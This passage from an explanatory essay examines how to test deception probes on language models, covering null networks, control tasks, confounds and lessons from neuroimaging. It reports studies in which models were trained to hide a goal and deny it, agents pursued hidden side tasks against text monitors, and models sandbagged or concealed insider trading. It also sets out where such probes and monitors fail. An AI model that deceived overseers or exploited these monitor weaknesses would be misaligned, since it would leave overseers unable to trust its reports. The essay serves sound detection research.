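The proposed test replaces guessing with the null model. The researcher first runs the whole analysis on the trained network and records a result, such as the probe's test accuracy. The researcher then creates B null networks, runs the same analysis on each, and computes

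p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The formula adds one to the numerator and denominator because, if the trained network were no different from the random ones, its result would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results. With 20 null networks, the correct formula gives p ≤ 0.05 only when the trained network ranks first, which has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. Without the added ones, second place would also count as significant (1/20 = 0.05), and the false-positive rate would be 2/21, or 9.5 per cent.

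The number of null networks limits how small p can be. With 100 of them, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A researcher who tests 80 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 80 would need at least 1,599 null networks for any layer to pass. Fewer are needed if the researcher uses the best layer's accuracy as the result and searches for the best layer again in every null network. Choosing the best of 80 then inflates both the observed and null results.

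### Three experiments with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three applications of the test, each with 100 null networks. The first concerns sentiment in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probes on the trained model beat guessing by a large margin at every layer, but their performance did not differ significantly from that of probes on the randomly reinitialised copies at any layer.

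This result does not show that BERT has no representation of sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and the test may have been too weak to confirm it. The probes had only 900 training sentences for activations of 768 numbers each, so they may have overfitted, which can hide a real difference between networks.

The second experiment used probes on BERT to identify the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

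In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, on the places' names. The probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. R² was already about 0.45 at the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before further processing. Here the null networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. Passing the embeddings through these random layers reduced R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null results.

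A probe can detect sentiment in a random network because even random embeddings give each word its own vector, which is the same every time the word appears. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with negative ones. Random layers scramble the vectors but leave enough intact for the probe to recognise the words. The network therefore supplies only the identity of the words, and the probe learns from its labels how those words relate to sentiment.

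A probe that predicts sentiment better than a coin flip may be using information already in the embeddings, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network worked out the sentiment. A more informative measure is how much more accurate a probe is on the trained network than on one with random layers. A layer with no gain may still contain the information, since most of what a probe needs to identify parts of speech is in the embeddings and survives the random layers. The missing gain means only that the experiment gives no reason to credit the trained layers with computing that information.

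### Control tasks

Researchers had worried about this for years before the salmon comparison. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network unchanged and changed the task. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they gave each distinct word a random tag, so "run" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence. The network could not have learned these arbitrary tags in training, so the probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

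They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Their main results came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and could memorise nearly everything, so its high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular method of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

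Probes with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in selectivity. A linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone might have suggested that training had added almost nothing.

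*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task is due to the probe alone. The paper's new prompting-based probe had the lowest selectivity of those compared, although another of its tests suggested the opposite. The objection is reasonable, because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the representation identifies the word, and some representations make this easier than others. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the network, which makes it useful for comparing probes on one layer but harder to interpret across models.

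In a study of deception, the counterpart of a word is a question. If a question or its paraphrases always had a deceptive answer, a probe could memorise the question instead of detecting deception. Contrast pairs prevent this because each question appears once under each label, but the probe could still use the instruction as a cue.

### Baselines for a deception probe

The choice of null depends on which explanation of the probe's success the researcher wants to exclude.

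| Baseline | What the researcher does | What a clear win over it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels "honest" and "deceptive" at random and repeats the analysis | Luck, overfitting, and the choice of the best layer if each repetition includes that choice |
| Randomised weights | Gives the same transcripts to an untrained copy of the model | Word identities and other cues that survive random layers |
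| Earlier checkpoint | Gives the same transcripts to a version saved before the training of interest | Anything the earlier version had already learned |
| Transcript-only classifier | Gives the text, without activations, to a separate classifier | Cues that this classifier can find in the text |

Shuffling the labels takes little compute because the researcher can reuse the stored activations. With contrast pairs, the researcher should swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, so that every question still has one version with each label. Kumar's probe would easily beat this baseline whether it detected deception or only the instruction, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and both.

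A model with randomised weights writes gibberish, which is neither honest nor deceptive, so it has to read transcripts that the trained model wrote. In Kumar's experiment, the two instructions contain different words, and even a random network carries some trace of earlier words forward to the last token. A probe on a random copy of Gemma 3 might well distinguish the two instructions. If it did so almost perfectly, the original score would be no evidence that Gemma 3 had learned anything about deception.

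*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests applying a random rotation to the activations, which takes even less compute. This null is useless for a linear probe that the researcher retrains after the rotation, because the probe's weights can rotate to match. With the usual penalty on large weights, the probe gets exactly the same score as before.

An earlier checkpoint is most useful when researchers know which stage of training produced the deception. For example, if they trained a model to hide a goal, they can give its denials to the checkpoint from before that training. If the probe scores the denials as deceptive there too, it is detecting something other than the hidden goal.

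Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, made a similar comparison within a single model. They trained it to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to keep behaving like the original model with free-tier customers. The system prompt stated which kind of customer was asking. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, their probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2 per cent of its denials to free-tier customers.

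The probe was therefore reacting to more than a denial or the topic, and training the goal into the weights was not enough to trigger it. But its AUROC for the free tier was 75 per cent, well above chance, so its scores still partly separated the two classes there, even though it almost never raised an alarm.

### When a transcript is enough

The claim that a probe detects a private state is hardest to defend when a text classifier matches the probe's AUROC. We can't tell from equal AUROCs whether the probe is picking up the same cues in the text, which the activations also encode, or detecting an internal state that is also obvious from the text.

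Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors on language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In some runs, the system prompt also gave the agent a hidden side task. The monitors were other language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. In a set of test environments called SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7 per cent and the best monitor 97.7. In another set, BashArena, the figures were 98.0 and 97.6.

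Such small differences can matter more at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, one type of probe on the largest Qwen model caught more of the steps taken after the side task had begun than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. That is an advantage for an alarm, although the researchers set each threshold on the same data they used to measure performance.

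This result is weaker evidence that the probe read the agent's intentions, because the activations could carry information from the system prompt, which the monitor never saw. A probe that only detected the instruction would have raised false alarms on the steps before the side task began, which counted as innocent. That limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because the same probe would have correctly classified the ordinary runs, which had no such instruction and in which every step counted as innocent.

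The transcript that the text monitor should receive therefore depends on the question. A developer choosing between a probe and a text monitor should give the monitor whatever text it would have in deployment. A researcher asking whether activations reveal more than the text should give the monitor everything the probed model had read, including the system prompt and any reasoning still in context.

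A probe has limited room to beat a baseline that reads the complete transcript, because processing the text cannot add information about it. The probe may still have an advantage because the model has already done the difficult processing, or because a probe takes far less compute to run than a second language model. Neither advantage shows that the model is concealing something. Showing concealment requires a label that depends on the model's weights, as it does when the same sentence is a lie from one model and true from another.

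Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood contextual if it contradicts something established earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output. They call other knowing falsehoods introspective, because identifying one requires knowledge of what the model believes. A careful enough reader can always detect contextual falsehoods, so a tie on them is unsurprising and doesn't count against the probe.

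The probes were trained on contextual falsehoods and tested on introspective ones. In the clearest test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. A reader of the transcripts could only have guessed which denial was false, but the probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent. Since the models had different weights, some unrelated difference between them might have helped. However, the probes also distinguished true from false denials within single models, with AUROCs above 90 per cent for five of the eight models tested. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, so together they make a fairly strong case that the probes detect something a transcript does not contain.

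Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and a denial. Across the eight models, this score had a median AUROC of 91.3 per cent, against 90.8 for the probe. Information about whether a model had lied was thus evidently available without a probe, in the model's output probabilities, even when the answer it gave was a lie. To support a claim that activations reveal what a model's output hides, a probe therefore has to beat this baseline as well. The best probes did so at strict thresholds in the agent experiments.

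When a probe and a text classifier score equally well, checking whether they make the same mistakes can reveal more. If combining them works better than using the text classifier alone, the probe picks up something that this classifier missed. When both score close to 100 per cent, there is too little room for improvement to test this, and only cases that the text cannot settle will help. Until someone finds such cases, a tie supports using the probe as an alarm that needs less computation, but not the claim that it reads a hidden state.

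### The objection that random networks are a low bar

A trained model differs from a random one in nearly everything it does, so beating random weights may seem too easy to be worth reporting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and calls the correction of such artefacts "a low bar". It argues that the comparison removes one kind of false discovery but doesn't solve the deeper problem that the data often fit more than one explanation.

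Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the available observations could determine it uniquely. The paper's more precise definition requires researchers to specify what they want to predict about the network, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. The task is identifiable if exactly one of those explanations has the lowest error. If several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, more data of the same kind will not separate them, and researchers should report all of them.

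In Kumar's main experiment, for example, the probe might detect the instruction to deceive, the falsehood of the answer or an intention to mislead. All three predict the same labels as long as the model obeys its instructions. A trained model may well differ from a random one in all three respects, so outperforming any number of random networks would not help determine which of them the probe detects.

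For causal experiments, where redundant pathways are a further difficulty, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. For probes, it recommends narrowing the range of admissible explanations, for instance by limiting the probe's complexity. But a simpler probe would not settle Kumar's case, because a linear probe can detect an instruction to deceive as easily as a lie. Kumar's separate test on correct answers given under the deceptive instruction helped because the explanations predicted different results there.

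This reply seems right, but it makes the method depend on the researcher's imagination. Researchers can generate a null network automatically, but to design a comparison that separates two explanations, they must have thought of both.

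## When the two conditions differ in more than honesty

Fresh test data protect against double dipping but not against a confound, which is anything other than the property of interest that also differs between the two conditions. If every deceptive response in a dataset follows a longer prompt than its honest counterpart, a probe that detects only long prompts will score well in cross-validation and on new examples made the same way.

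Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the label, and is reflected in the recorded data. Their example is a decoder that distinguishes men's brains from women's on structural scans. Men's intracranial volume is about 15 per cent larger on average, so the decoder could do well by measuring size, and it would do equally well on new participants. A researcher looking for local differences in anatomy would learn nothing about them from the decoder's accuracy.

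A developer who only needs accurate predictions can tolerate a confound as long as it accompanies deception wherever the probe is used. In most training data the confound is an instruction to deceive, but developers worry most about cases where a model deceives without being told to.

The argument from a working probe to a detector of honesty runs as follows:

1. The two sets of responses differ in honesty.
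2. They differ in nothing else that the activations register.
3. The probe separates them on fresh data.
4. Therefore, the probe detects honesty.

Good test scores support only the third step. The second step is very demanding because a language model's activations reflect almost everything about a text, including its topic, length, style and supposed speaker, and a probe with thousands of weights can use any of these features.

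### Cognitive subtraction

Neuroscientists relied on a similar premise long before they used decoders. In cognitive subtraction, a researcher scans people during a task and during a control task that is meant to lack exactly one mental process, then attributes the difference in activity to that process. To study lying, a researcher would subtract the activity during truthful answers from the activity during lies. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders had applied the same reasoning to reaction times in the 1860s.

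The method assumes that a process can be added to a task without changing the others, an assumption known as pure insertion. If T is the original task and P the added process, then

activity(T with P) − activity(T) = effect of P + change that P causes in T

and the subtraction isolates P only if the last term is zero. It often isn't. A person who has to lie still reads the question and recalls the answer, but may read more carefully, hold the answer in mind for longer, and respond more slowly.

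The blood-oxygen response tends to grow with the time spent on a task. As *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* explains, two conditions may therefore differ in activation only because one takes longer. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies in which only 9 per cent had explicitly modelled reaction time. *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* compared trials with and without conflicting information. After matching the trials for reaction time, it found no difference in a frontal region associated with conflict, although it could not exclude a small remaining effect.

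A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it has no direct counterpart to a slow response. The closest equivalents are probably the length of the prompt and response, and the model's uncertainty about the next token.

### Difficulty mistaken for a rule

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) showed in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* that balancing a confound across the group rules it out as an explanation in conventional analyses of activation, but not in decoding. Researchers sometimes dismiss reaction time, for example, because participants take equally long over both tasks on average, but it could still explain why a decoder can distinguish the tasks.

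Discover Magazine illustrated the point with people who imagine apples in one task and bananas in the other. Suppose half of them find apples harder to imagine and the rest find bananas harder. Suppose also that a brain region responds only to effort, and its signal is one unit higher in whichever task a person finds harder. The apple signal minus the banana signal is then +1 for half the people and −1 for the rest. These differences average zero, so a conventional group analysis correctly finds no overall difference between the tasks.

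A decoder, however, is usually trained separately for each person, and can learn which task gives the higher signal in that person. If it is right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, the group average is also 70 per cent. Opposite differences between people don't cancel, because accuracy doesn't show which task gave the higher signal. The researcher may then conclude that the region represents kinds of fruit.

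Todd and colleagues found this pattern in their own fMRI data, from participants who followed different rules linking stimuli to responses. Conventional analysis showed no difference between the rules, while decoding appeared to reveal representations of them in prefrontal cortex. When the researchers controlled for each person's differences in reaction time, the decoding result disappeared.

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied that reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding in their own data. They agreed that decoding gains sensitivity but loses specificity, but did not think this was a reason to prefer a less sensitive method. Later results suggest that such confounds can matter but have to be checked case by case. In *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal*, the difficulty of a motion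 task changed the activity patterns in all seven visual regions examined. By contrast, in *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, people took longer to make judgements about themselves than about others, but a decoder trained to tell slow blocks from fast ones reached only 51.71 per cent accuracy, not significantly above chance. The decoder for self and other reached 63.14 per cent, so speed probably does not explain its success.

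Researchers likewise train each probe on a single model, but often average AUROCs over several models. Suppose one model writes longer answers when it lies and another writes shorter ones. The average length over both models could be the same for lies and honest answers, even if each probe relied entirely on length. Researchers therefore need to check for confounds within each model.

### How Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built their probe

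Many deception probes follow *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). Its probes were meant to detect the intention to deceive, whereas most earlier probes classified statements as true or false.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. It uses contrast pairs like the earlier ones about the Eiffel Tower, in which the same simple fact follows an honest instruction in one version and a deceptive instruction in the other. The researchers insert the responses and record the model's activations as it processes them. These data are called off-policy because the model did not write the responses. The researchers then train a logistic regression to predict which instruction preceded the response, using the activation at every response token except the last five.

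The two versions differ only in the instruction and its effects, but one of those effects is easy to miss. A true statement obeys the instruction to be honest and disobeys the instruction to be deceptive. By the end of the sentence, the "deceptive" examples are therefore also those in which the text departs from what the model was told to write, and to which it probably assigns a lower probability. Leaving out the last five tokens reduces this problem, since "The blue whale is the" could still lead to a truth or a lie. (Natarajan and colleagues say that the omission stops the probe from detecting whether the fact is true, but that could not distinguish two versions of the same sentence anyway.)

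Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B's own responses. In some scenarios the model acted as a stock trader that had used inside information and then hid this in a report or denied it when questioned. In others it deliberately did badly on a capability test (sandbagging) or played a character with a reason to deceive. The probe's AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

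The probe transfers impressively from one-line facts to insider trading, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that it had learned the exact words of the training instruction. The false-positive rate is less reassuring because ordinary chat contains few honest responses that resemble deception. A probe that reacts to role-play, fiction or pressure to lie could still meet the 1 per cent target.

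Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses and that some errors arose from combining many tokens' scores into one. They also cite later work in which similar probes flagged fiction and harmless role-play, which suggests that the probes may partly distinguish statements of fact from other kinds of writing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

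### Changing the instruction

If a probe detects deception in general, the exact wording of the training instructions should matter little. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by writing 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. They trained 2,000 probes that differed in instruction pair, set of facts, choice of tokens and layer, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained.

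| Choice | Gemma 2 9B (% of variance) | Llama 3.3 70B (% of variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Set of facts | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Tokens | 0.6 | 0.3 |

These shares depend partly on the range of options tested. The researchers tried only three layers in the smaller model, compared with dozens of instruction pairs, and a wider range of layers might have explained more. But the instruction pair had by far the largest share in both models, so a wider range is unlikely to change the ranking.

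The figures show that the subject of the facts hardly matters. They don't establish Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that the probes detect intent rather than content, because a probe that only classifies instructions would also change when the instructions change.

The researchers then tested the probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets of the model's own responses, taken from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive model outputs. The original instruction pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689. Using a few held-out examples to choose the best single probe for all ten datasets raised the average to 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset instead raised it to 0.797.

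The larger gain comes partly from selection, because the researchers picked each specialised probe by its score on the same dataset used to measure the gain. To see how much of the ranking was luck, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45 per cent of the time, against 6.25 per cent by chance, so the differences between probes are largely real. They also generated artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception. The probe trained for the right kind beat the original probe in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. The gain of 0.032 seems more realistic for a developer who does not know in advance how a model will deceive.

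On one dataset, in which a model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. It tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answers truthfully, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it would be detecting something closer to disobedience.

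### Separating truth from obedience

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Filtering by a language model and by hand left 8,916 responses written by the three models.

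In this form, the dataset has the familiar flaw that the system prompt alone predicts the label. The researchers therefore made a second version in which the character's prompt, such as the flat-earther's, came before both the true answer and the false one, so a probe could no longer succeed by recognising the prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly on this version.

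To find out why, they built three datasets in which truth went against a suspected confound:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model assigns a false answer a higher probability than a true one.
- **A character's belief.** The system prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say it.
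- **Compliance.** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

Each of the eight probes failed on at least one of these datasets. The researchers then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which answers conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best overall. This shows that the confounds come from the training data, since the earlier probes were linear too. But the study is a preprint, and the same team designed both the tests and the probe that passed them, so the probe has not yet been shown to work on other confounds.

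The result also depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie, so they would say the flat-earther is lying. Someone who thinks an actor reciting lines isn't lying would accept a probe that didn't flag the flat-earther's answers, and would treat the default assistant's belief as the confound.

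Their second version also shows why the source of the text matters. They took the true answers from the assistant and pasted them in after the character's prompt, where the model would not normally have written them. Off-policy text like this lets researchers match conditions exactly, but it may not match what the model was about to produce. Using the model's own responses avoids that mismatch, but honest and deceptive responses may then differ in length, style and much else. Both sources have confounds, so a probe that works on both is more convincing than one that works on only one.

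### Changes of style and format

Even a probe that has learned to detect the instruction may rely on some superficial effect of the instruction on the response. In a preprint, Kumar tested this by asking the Gemma 3 models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a sarcastic speaker. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses. Probes with nearly perfect AUROCs on plain answers fell to an average of 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4-billion, 0.609 for the 12-billion and 0.485 for the 27-billion. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probes had used.

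Kumar then trained new probes for two of the models on plain answers plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on the unfamiliar styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The comparison doesn't support Kumar's conclusion that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data, because for the largest model the first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged about 0.92 over the eight styles. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the recovery from 0.485, and the varied training data for roughly the last 0.07.

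Adding pirates and poets to the training data also does not resolve the earlier doubt about Kumar's probes. Every deceptive example still follows an instruction to deceive, and Kumar accepts that the improved probes may just be better at recognising that instruction.

Changing the whole scenario is a harder test. Kumar also trained probes on role-played deception and on cases where a model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. For the largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies about facts had an AUROC of 0.147 on the belief cases. It scored the honest response above the deceptive one about 85 per cent of the time, too often to be chance. The feature the probe learned must correlate with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

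Kumar tested whether a poor choice of layer caused the failure by retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset, but this did not help on average. The exact size of the failure is uncertain because the six transfer scores for the largest model average 0.42, while the follow-up gives 0.602 for what should be the same quantity.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports much better transfer. To test transfer across subjects, Nyoma trained a probe on honest answers and lies about 12 facts from one subject (geography, science or history), then tested it on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But the design has an obvious confound, because every lie followed the same role-play prompt, which invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the role-play prompt would also score 1.000. The signal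 was detectable at every layer tested, as expected of a cue on the surface of the text. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

In a further experiment, Nyoma changed the template by adding lies from a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false, then trained on one format and tested on the other. To compare different models, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The average AUROC was 0.933 when only the model changed and 0.821 when the format changed too. Nyoma concludes that the signal is not an artefact of the template. The result does rule out reliance on the exact wording, but both formats present lying as part of a game, so a probe that detected games could transfer between them.

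Prompt length was another possible confound, because the prompts for lies were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Transfer from English to four other languages stayed at 1.000, but transfer from one of the other models to Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 0.96 to almost zero. Nyoma could not tell whether length had been the cue or the padding had disturbed Phi-3. Like Kumar's paper, *Rift* is a preprint by a single author. It uses small models and few facts, so its perfect scores are weak evidence.

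### How much each remedy can remove

The most direct remedy is counterbalancing, or designing the conditions so that the confound is independent of the label. Researchers comparing faces and houses, for example, would choose pictures with similar brightness and texture in both categories. Brain researchers often can't do this in advance, because they don't know a participant's reaction times or head movements until after the scan. They may instead discard data until the two groups match. Snoek and colleagues found that discarding data this way makes accuracy too high, because it tends to remove the examples that are hardest to classify.

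Researchers who study language models can write as many new examples as they need, so they rarely have to discard any. The shared prompt that von Klinski and colleagues used is a form of counterbalancing. Counterbalancing becomes harder as the number of confounds grows. Crossing honesty with five other two-valued variables requires 2⁶ = 64 kinds of example and covers only the confounds the researcher has thought of. Some confounds can't be crossed with honesty at all. A model that deceives to reach a goal has to have the goal, just as a person who lies for money is also acting selfishly. An honest comparison that keeps the goal may no longer involve the same conflict.

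When a confound is measurable but not balanced, researchers can regress it out. For each voxel or each entry of the activation, they estimate how much the value x changes with the confound c and subtract the predicted part:

x′ = x − βc

The decoder then works with x′. Snoek and colleagues found that estimating β once from all the data makes accuracy too low, sometimes significantly below chance. Estimating it separately within each cross-validation fold removed this bias. Kumar used regression to test whether deception probes were only measuring a model's uncertainty about the next token. Across four models and three datasets, removing uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, which is good evidence against that explanation.

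Regression can't help with the most important confound, the instruction itself. If every deceptive example has the instruction and no honest one does, c is identical to the label. Subtracting its effect removes the entire average difference between the two groups, including any part due to deception. A linear regression may also miss nonlinear effects, although these matter less when the probe is linear too.

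Training a probe on one format and testing it on another requires no list of confounds. Success rules out cues found only in the training format as the explanation, but not cues that both formats share. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have no common representation of deception, or the probe may have missed one.

Some evidence suggests that probes do miss such a signal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of 0.706 on reports that hid insider trading, 0.874 on denials of it and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers then searched for a small set of the training data's principal components that would transfer better. When restricted to the best 8 to 15, a probe trained only on role-play reached 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The training data therefore contained a direction that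 transferred better than the one ordinary training had found.

That search used labelled examples from the test scenarios, so it shows only how much improvement is possible. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without seeing those examples, the AUROC rose to 0.881 on the reports (78 per cent of the possible gain) but only to 0.662 on sandbagging (25 per cent). The evidence comes from a workshop paper on one model and one training dataset. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) supports the general idea, since its probes also transferred better when restricted to a few directions along which a model's roles differ.

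A more reliable approach is to train on many formats at once. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds of data together performed well on all of them. However, this approach leaves fewer unfamiliar formats for testing the probe, and the relevant question for safety is how it performs on a kind of deception missing from its training data.

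Researchers can also use honest examples that are harder to tell from deception. A probe should not flag things that only resemble deception, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. Useful examples include fiction, openly announced role-play, honest mistakes, and truthful answers from a model pressured or instructed to lie. The probe von Klinski and colleagues trained suggests that such examples can break a false association without a more complex classifier.

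No set of negatives is complete, but each kind added makes the false-positive rate more informative, especially if researchers report the rate for each kind separately. If Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had set their threshold on truthful answers from corporate spokespeople as well as on ordinary chat, the Boeing error would have counted as a false positive, and the probe would probably have detected fewer lies at the same nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

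## Reverse inference: from a signal to a mental state

False-positive rates for different kinds of honest text also matter to anyone interpreting a single flag. Researchers test a probe on replies they have already labelled as deceptive or honest, and measure how often it flags each kind. But a user who sees a flag wants to know how likely the reply is to be deceptive, which depends partly on how common deception is and on what else triggers the probe.

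Neuroscientists met this problem with brain regions. In a typical experiment they give people a task that involves some mental process and see which regions become active, which is called forward inference. Reverse inference goes from activity in a region back to the process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of it in fMRI papers and set out its usual form:

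1. In the present study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people engaged in mental process X.
3. Therefore, task A engages process X.

One of his examples is an fMRI study of rats. The striatum, which neuroscientists associate with reward, was more active when rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

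The argument is invalid because both premises can be true and the conclusion false. It has the same form as "if it rained, the pavement is wet; the pavement is wet; so it rained", when someone could have washed the pavement. The argument would be valid if region Z were active only during process X, but few regions are that specialised. The striatum, for instance, also helps to control movement.

Poldrack thought reverse inference was useful for finding hypotheses and did not want researchers to abandon it. An invalid argument can still provide evidence, as a wet pavement is evidence of rain. When the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" began to spread through peer reviews, Poldrack (2013) objected in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* that he had never called the practice wholly fallacious. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish weak from strong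 reverse inference. In the weak kind, researchers use the signal to pick out a hypothesis worth testing. In the strong kind, which most of the dispute concerns, they take the signal as a reason to accept the hypothesis.

### Language and Broca's area

Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

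P(X | Z) / P(not X | Z) = [P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)]

The last factor is the prior odds, or how likely process X was before anyone looked at the scan. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, which compares how often the region is active with the process and without it. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds. Activity in a region provides no evidence of language if the region is active in 90 per cent of both language tasks and other tasks, because the ratio is then 1.

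Poldrack estimated the ratio for Broca's area, a left frontal brain region that textbooks link to language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how many of these comparisons reported activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
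| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 per cent) and 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 per cent), so the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is about 2.3. If the prior probability that a task involves language is 0.5, activity in the region raises it to 0.69. Poldrack cites a convention that treats a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 as weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 as moderate, and one above 10 as strong.

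The starting value of 0.5 was only an example, and it gives a stronger result than the counts alone. Language comparisons make up 27 per cent of the database. If a comparison drawn at random shows activity in the region, the probability that it involves language rises to 45 per cent (166 of 365), so it is still more likely to involve something else.

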